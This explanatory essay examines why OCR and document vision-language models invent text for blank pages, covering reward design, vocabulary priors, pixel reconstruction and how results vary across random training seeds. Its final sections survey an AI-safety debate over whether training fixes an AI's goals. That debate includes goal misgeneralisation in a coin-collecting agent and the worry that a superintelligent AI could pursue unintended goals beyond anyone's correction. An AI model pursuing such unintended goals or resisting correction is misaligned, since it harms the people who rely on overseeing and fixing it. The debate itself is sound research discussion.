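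They preferred tests to edit distance because edit distance can penalise harmless differences. For instance, a caption may correctly come before or after the paragraph beside it, but edit distance heavily penalises whichever order differs from the reference. However, tests rarely detect additions. If the model adds an invented 80-character sentence to the end of a 1,000-character page, its edit-distance score falls from 1 to 0.93, but the share of tests it passes usually stays the same.

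On an empty page, only the general checks for repetitions and wrong-language characters would apply. An empty output and a fluent invented paragraph would both pass them. All such outputs would get the same reward and an advantage of zero, so training wouldn't favour any of them.

Poznanski and colleagues gave an additional reward if the output ended with the end-of-sequence token. This discourages repetition loops, which continue until the program cuts them off. But an empty output and an invented letter both end with that token, so the reward doesn't train the model to stop before writing anything. A further reward, for putting information about the page at the top of the output, also applies equally to both.

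One solution would be a test for blank pages that only an empty output can pass. Reinforcement learning can make empty outputs more likely only if the model sometimes produces them. If the chance of stopping immediately were 1 in 7,600, as in the translation model that Shi and colleagues studied, a group of 28 outputs would contain an empty one for only about one blank page in 270. In every other group, all outputs would fail and have an advantage of zero. When an empty output did appear, its advantage would be 5.2, which would strongly reinforce it. Supervised training on a few blank pages first would make empty outputs common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them.

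The pages used for reinforcement learning came from documents with difficult content, such as mathematical papers, so blank pages were probably rare or absent. Adding reinforcement learning, new data and the averaging of six trained models raised the overall score on olmOCR-Bench from 78.5 to 82.4. Scores rose in every category, including old scans (from 43.9 to 47.7), so there was no measured loss of accuracy on readable text.

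The output format also affects how easily a decoder can stop. The first olmOCR wrote in the JSON data format, which required it to close every quotation mark and bracket before ending. Poznanski and colleagues switched to YAML, which needs fewer closing symbols, and had to retry far fewer failed attempts. They suspect the model could now produce the end token as soon as it had finished the text. They also saw more repetition loops with JSON. The switch had no measurable effect on benchmark scores.

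### Training on random strings

The words in the training images determine what a decoder's language prior contains. *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on pictures of single words, such as shop signs, before document VLMs became common. The researchers generated about 7 million training images of dictionary words and another 7 million of random strings with the same range of lengths. They trained recognition models on one set, the other, or an equal mix of both, for the same number of steps.

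The dictionary contained 3,172 words, all from five of the test collections. A sixth collection, IIIT-5k, had clearer images, some showing words in the dictionary and some showing other words. For a reader with an attention decoder, which is autoregressive, the percentages of words read correctly were:

| Training text | IIIT-5k, word in dictionary | IIIT-5k, word not in dictionary | Five other collections |
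|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words | 93.7% | 61.0% | 85.7% |
| Random strings | 83.2% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| Equal mixture | 93.0% | 80.1% | 81.8% |

Replacing half of the dictionary words with random strings raised accuracy on unknown words by 19 points. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on clear images of known words and by 3.9 points on the five other collections, where many images were blurred or distorted. Knowledge of likely words helps more when the image is poor, so losing some of it lowers accuracy more on those images.

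The test probably overstates this drawback because the dictionary came from the test collections, an ideal match that developers rarely have. The mixture also did better on unknown words than random strings alone did, probably because the unknown words were mostly real words, which share common letter sequences with those in the dictionary.

Vocabulary accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy between known and unknown words. Even the reader trained on random strings was about 10 points less accurate on the images of unknown words, so those images must have been harder. Subtracting those 10 points leaves about 23 points for the attention decoder. The same calculation gives about 8 points for a CTC reader and about 3 for one that located each character separately.

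A CTC reader can still depend on vocabulary. Adding a module that combined information from across the image increased the CTC reader's total difference from 18.0 to 24.1 points. Mixing in random strings also helped CTC less. Without the extra module, its accuracy rose by 0.7 points on unknown words but fell by 8.0 points on the five other collections.

Wan and colleagues avoided this drawback almost entirely by training the attention decoder together with the reader that located separate characters, so that each learned from the other. With dictionary words alone, the attention decoder's accuracy on unknown words rose from 61.0% to 77.6%, and its accuracy on known words did not fall in either group of images. *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) describes a later method that also reduced the gap in accuracy between known and unknown words, by training a network to represent the same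 character similarly in different words.

None of these experiments used blank images. An autoregressive decoder trained on random strings would probably still invent text for a blank image, because its prior would still contain no empty texts. But after any letter, many continuations would be almost equally likely, so the output would look more like "xq7rl" than like a surname, which would make the error easier for a reader or a program to notice.

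### Language-model decoders and image reconstruction

Many document VLMs start with a decoder pretrained on large amounts of text, so random strings in the training images can only partly change its prior. The natural test would be to train two copies of a document model on the same images, one with a pretrained decoder and one with a randomly initialized one, but the available comparisons vary too many other things at once.

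Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence with their scrambled-text test. When they reduced the longest side of the images from 1,288 to 448 pixels, accuracy on scrambled text fell by 38.5 points for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and by 56.8 for dots.mocr. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the accuracy gap between coherent and scrambled text grew from 3.6 to 31.0 points. These models relied more on context as the images got worse. But scrambled text is also unfamiliar to the models and may break into unusual tokens, so Liu and colleagues caution that the gap is not a full measure of reliance on the prior.

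On CHAOS-Bench, the test of altered words in academic papers, HunyuanOCR-1.5 preserved more than twice as many of the altered words as PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, even though its language model is twice as large, at 0.6 billion parameters. Differences in the image encoder or training data can therefore outweigh the size of the language model.

The reconstruction task that Liu and colleagues added to the pretraining of MonkeyOCRv2 acts on the image encoder instead. The combined loss for writing the text and reconstructing the pixels was

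L = L(text) + λ × average of (reconstructed pixel − original pixel)²

with λ set to 1. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which an encoder can reduce even if it discards details that a decoder could guess from context. The second term increases if the encoder loses a stroke, whether or not the letter was predictable. After pretraining, they removed the part that reconstructed pixels and connected the encoder to a pretrained language model of 0.6 billion parameters.

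They trained a version without the second term for comparison:

| Test | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words preserved, CHAOS-Bench | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Scrambled text, 448 pixels | 55.4% | 72.1% |
| Coherent text, 448 pixels | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Coherent text, 616 pixels | 96.2% | 97.2% |

Reconstruction also improved accuracy on readable text. It requires extra computation during pretraining but none when the model reads a page. The gain on CHAOS-Bench was a modest 2.6 percentage points, or about one more preserved word in every 38. A larger encoder with the same training preserved 17.9% of altered words, so it still lost more than four out of five by this measure.

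Comparisons with other models give less clear evidence on whether closer attention to the image reduces ordinary accuracy. On OmniDocBench, a test of ordinary document reading, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 96.33 and the larger MonkeyOCRv2 model scored 91.57. But dots.ocr scored 90.77 and preserved only 3.0% of the altered words, so a model can be worse on both tests. Comparing the versions trained with and without reconstruction gives better evidence because their training was otherwise the same.

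Reconstruction might also help with blank pages. Every pixel has a target, including those in margins and empty areas, so the encoder has to represent where the paper is blank. The decoder must still learn to use this information to stop. Liu and colleagues did not test reconstruction on blank pages.

Other choices in the same project may have strengthened or weakened the language prior. Liu and colleagues added training images of random character combinations to cover rare symbols, and these images also make context less useful. For difficult sources such as newspapers and handwritten notes, however, they used a language model to check whether the transcribed text made sense in the annotated order, and discarded pages that failed. This removes many errors in reading order, but it could also remove correctly transcribed pages whose text is incoherent, and training on those pages would teach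 a decoder to rely on the image more than on the language prior.

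## Whether networks trained alike behave alike on unfamiliar inputs

Developers choose the data, the loss and the output layer, but they rarely choose the random seed for its effect on the result. The seed is a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. If a recogniser invents text for an empty page, retraining it with other seeds would help locate the cause. A fault that appears in every run probably comes from the data or the architecture, while one that appears in only some runs depends on the seed.

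In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many networks that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Such networks can still behave differently on inputs from outside that distribution. The researchers contrast this with structural faults, which identically trained networks should share. They mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the label in the training data, so any accurate network would tend to use them.

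### Equal loss, different answers

The made-up network for "1", "7" and "8" shows how two networks might match on every digit but differ on a blank image. Suppose every digit image has exactly 100 ink pixels, and we lower each of unit B's 784 pixel weights by 0.01 and raise its bias by 1. For any digit, the two changes cancel because 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the loss and the accuracy on new digits stay the same.

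A black image has no ink, so only the change in bias affects it. The bias of unit B rises from −0.2 to 0.8. The probability of "1" falls from 0.72 to 0.28, while that of "7" rises from 0.20 to 0.38 and that of the third digit from 0.08 to 0.34, so the network now returns "7" instead of "1".

Both networks have the same loss, but gradient descent would hardly ever turn one into the other. Each training step moves the bias and the 100 weights under the ink by the same amount. This exchange moves them in opposite directions, by amounts that cancel exactly, so only the random starting weights contribute to it. If those weights have a typical size of about 0.036 and the biases start at 0, networks trained from two different seeds will usually differ by about 1% of the exchange. The seed also affects which strokes each hidden unit responds to, which could change the answer much more.

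D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which the starting point does decide the result. In a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day when β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also when β is 0.5 and D is 3.33. The two pairs therefore fit the early data equally well, but at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious with the first pair and 9% with the second. When they fitted the model to early infections by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

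### Fifty networks from one recipe

D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect of the seed by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, which started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the last stage of training. They tested both groups on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread below is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

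| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Among copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds, the spread in accuracy was over 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on corrupted images, so a developer could not use it to pick the more robust copies. But nearly every copy must have lost more than 45 percentage points on pixelated images. The data and the architecture accounted for most of that loss, and the seed changed it by a few points.

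Two networks with equal accuracy can still disagree, because they may be right about different images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 chose different classes for 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. They agreed on the other 49.1% of ObjectNet, but each copy was right about only 25.9% of it, so they must have given the same wrong answer for at least 23.2% of the photographs. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so chance cannot explain this many shared errors.

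*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* reports similar evidence from digits. In its brightness-reversal experiment, accuracy fell sharply in every run, but by very different amounts.

Confidence can also vary with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of these networks had about equally reliable confidence on every familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. An archive that sets a rejection threshold for a recogniser may therefore need to recheck that threshold after retraining, especially if pages come from a new scanner.

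Associations learned from text also vary between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, using a different seed each time. When the models rated how similar two sentences were, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The models also associated occupations with men or women, and the correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The language prior of a document model might vary between seeds in the same way, although BERT, unlike such a model, does not write text token by token.

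### Using disagreement as a warning

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, put differences between seeds to practical use. They trained several networks on the whole MNIST training set, each with its own starting weights and image order, and averaged their probabilities. For M networks, the average is

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

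Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then showed these digit networks the printed letters of notMNIST, which had produced high confidence in Hendrycks and Gimpel's single network. Averaging more networks spread the probabilities for letters more evenly across the possible digits, while those for digit images stayed concentrated on one answer.

They define disagreement as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network's probabilities and the networks' average. Suppose each of five networks gives one digit a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. If that digit is different for every network, the highest averaged probability is 0.19 and the disagreement is 6.5. If it is the same for all five, its averaged probability is 0.91 and the disagreement is 0.

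The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. An ensemble therefore gives little warning when the training data lead every network in it to the same wrong answer. If five digit classifiers trained alike all returned "1" for a white page, the ensemble would be as confident as any one of them.

Comparing several readings might work better for document models because these models can invent text in many different ways. In the Uruguayan archive, different VLMs wrote different words for the same unreadable region, and a program could have flagged the mismatch. But those VLMs differed in training data and architecture, and copies of one model trained with different seeds might write the same words. Nobody appears to have tested this.

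### Evidence that networks resemble each other

Other research has found that separately trained networks are more alike than they appear from their weights. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues connected the weights of separately trained image classifiers by continuous paths along which the loss stayed low, so the training runs had not each ended in an isolated valley. Moschella and colleagues reported in 2022 that separately trained networks can arrange their internal representations so similarly that part of one network can use another's activations without further training.

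A possible explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. According to this account, simple functions need fewer precisely tuned weights, so they correspond to larger regions of low loss, where gradient descent is more likely to end up. If so, the number of weight settings that fit the training data is much larger than the number of different behaviours training is likely to produce.

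None of these findings guarantees the same output for a blank image. The exchange in unit B is itself a low-loss path, because making the change gradually keeps the loss constant. Yet the answer for a black image switches from "1" to "7" after 85% of the change. A low-loss path can only show agreement on the images used to calculate the loss.

Similar representations are better evidence, but researchers usually compare them on images like the training images. Two networks may arrange the digits the same way and still place a blank image differently. They can also give almost the same probabilities and return different digits. If a network's output for a blank image matched the digit frequencies in MNIST, the logit for "1" would exceed the logit for "7" by only 0.07, so a slightly larger difference between seeds would change the digit the network returns. In an autoregressive decoder, an equally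 small difference at the first token could change the whole line.

It is also hard to know in advance which function is simple for a network. Two stopping rules fit an autoregressive reader's training lines, and the shorter one depends only on whether unread ink remains. If the reader learns the shorter rule, it should return nothing for a blank image. But every training line also trains the decoder not to stop at the first step, so the longer rule may be easier to learn.

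Fooling images provide more direct evidence because they test networks on unfamiliar inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on such images, points out that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others, sometimes into choosing the same wrong class. This would be surprising if every network had its own accidental bugs. The essay discusses the proposal that these alterations exploit patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. In one experiment that supports this proposal, a network trained only on altered images did well on ordinary ones.

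Nguyen and colleagues trained digit networks that differed only in their starting weights. When a patterned image fooled one network, another gave it the same label far more often than chance would predict, but the networks still disagreed on more than half of these images.

A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues, however, suggests that networks trained alike can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer and found that two networks with different random weights had the same error on ordinary inputs but computed very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could triple its error while barely affecting the other. Training changed only the output weights in these networks, so their hidden units could not learn the same features. In ordinary networks, training adjusts the hidden layers too, which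 may be why fooling images transfer between them.

### Recent measurements

Studies from 2026 have found both large and small effects of the seed, depending on what they measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether a program can prove that no small change to an image will alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best and worst networks. The paper cites an earlier study of 50 ImageNet networks, in which ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. A network can score badly on the robustness test without making more mistakes, because the proof has to cover every small change.

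*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports much less variation. It measures how far an image has to change before MNIST networks trained with five different seeds misread it. For any one image, this distance varied less between seeds than it did between images for a single seed. But networks with similar distances could still make different mistakes.

In robot control, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares five pairs of networks with different seeds. One network in each pair has a symmetry of the task built in, and the other is ordinary. Only the ordinary networks got worse in unfamiliar conditions, which the paper attributes to architecture. Likewise, in Zhang and colleagues' copying experiment, only the convolutional network did reasonably well on images that weren't digits.

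None of this directly measures agreement on blank images. The closest evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, whose networks with biases averaged 10.28% accuracy over three training runs on digits dimmed almost to nothing. If each run always returned a single digit, only two combinations would give that average. Either all three returned "7", or one returned "1" and two returned "8". The average isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether each run's answers were constant.

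Researchers could test this directly on small recognisers with little computing power. They could train ten copies with different seeds and give them all the same blank images, noise and stained paper. They would need to record separately whether each copy returns text, which text it returns and how confident it is, because the copies could all return text but differ in what it says and in their confidence. Repeating this with several training sets would show whether the data or the seed matters more.

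### The counting argument in AI safety

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether training reliably produces the same behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, partly because many different systems could do well in training, so success in training does not establish what an AI will pursue afterwards. They suggest that a powerful AI might even end up with different preferences if developers trained it twice.

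The essayist Zack M. Davis agrees that superintelligent AI is dangerous but thinks this argument is wrong as it is often stated. It counts the functions that fit the training data as if they were equally probable, but gradient descent is much more likely to find some than others. He compares this to a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but the tosses are still good evidence that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

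Davis also argues that a plain count would rule out the image classifiers and language models that already work. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an earlier post, makes a similar point about overfitting. Far more functions memorise the training examples and fail on new ones than generalise correctly, so a count would wrongly predict that large networks never generalise.

Davis's best experimental example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When they placed the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels, the network learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels. Davis thinks the real difficulty is that developers may not know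 which data would lead to the behaviour they want.

His opponents, some of them MIRI staff, reply that a predictable result can still be the wrong one. The simplest function that fits the data may have properties its developers never thought to check. One opponent draws an analogy to tigers, whose prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Natural selection made tigers hard for prey to see but left them bright orange to human eyes. Similarly, training would shape an AI only in the ways that the data and tests cover. The opponents think developers must show that this coverage includes everything that matters, and that they have not yet done so.

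Other opponents accept that simple functions are more probable. They weight functions by their probability and conclude that most of the total probability still belongs to functions that generalise in unintended ways. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* likewise objects that the post refutes only a simplistic version of the argument. The weighted version avoids Davis's coin objection, but it depends on an estimate of what gradient descent favours, which nobody can yet calculate for large networks.

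*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange about a more testable prediction. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing networks that fail on specially chosen inputs, however much computing power developers used. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that training on such inputs would probably fix the problem, given large enough networks and enough data. The essay cites later experiments in which images altered to mislead networks trained this way also changed how people classified them, and cautiously takes this as a sign that Christiano may be right.

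Both sides accept that developers may choose the wrong data. They disagree more about whether the training process adds much unpredictability. If it does, developers have to test every trained network separately. Otherwise, they can learn much of what they need by studying the data and experimenting with smaller networks. The ImageNet results suggest that developers need to do both, since the copies shared most but not all of their failures.

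### Regular faults that nobody foresaw

Two small examples from text recognition show that a fault can be traceable to the data and still surprise the people involved. A loader that skipped blank pages probably caused olmOCR to invent text for them, and Hubert's network had not been trained on his form of "h". Anyone who had checked the training data for blank pages or European handwriting could have predicted trouble. This supports Davis's view that the data explain much of a network's behaviour, but it also supports his opponents, because these people had full access to their data and found the gap only after the network had failed.

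These cases are weaker evidence about the effect of the seed. Poznanski and colleagues did not report results for several copies of olmOCR trained without blank pages, and Hubert did not retrain his network. Based on the end-token argument, other seeds would probably also have produced a model that rarely stops immediately, but we can't infer from it which words each copy would write.

The examples are also little evidence of how likely the outcome in the book is. A recogniser that invents a sentence does not pursue a goal, and its developers can find the fault, add training examples and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with AI systems so powerful that nobody might be able to correct the first serious failure.
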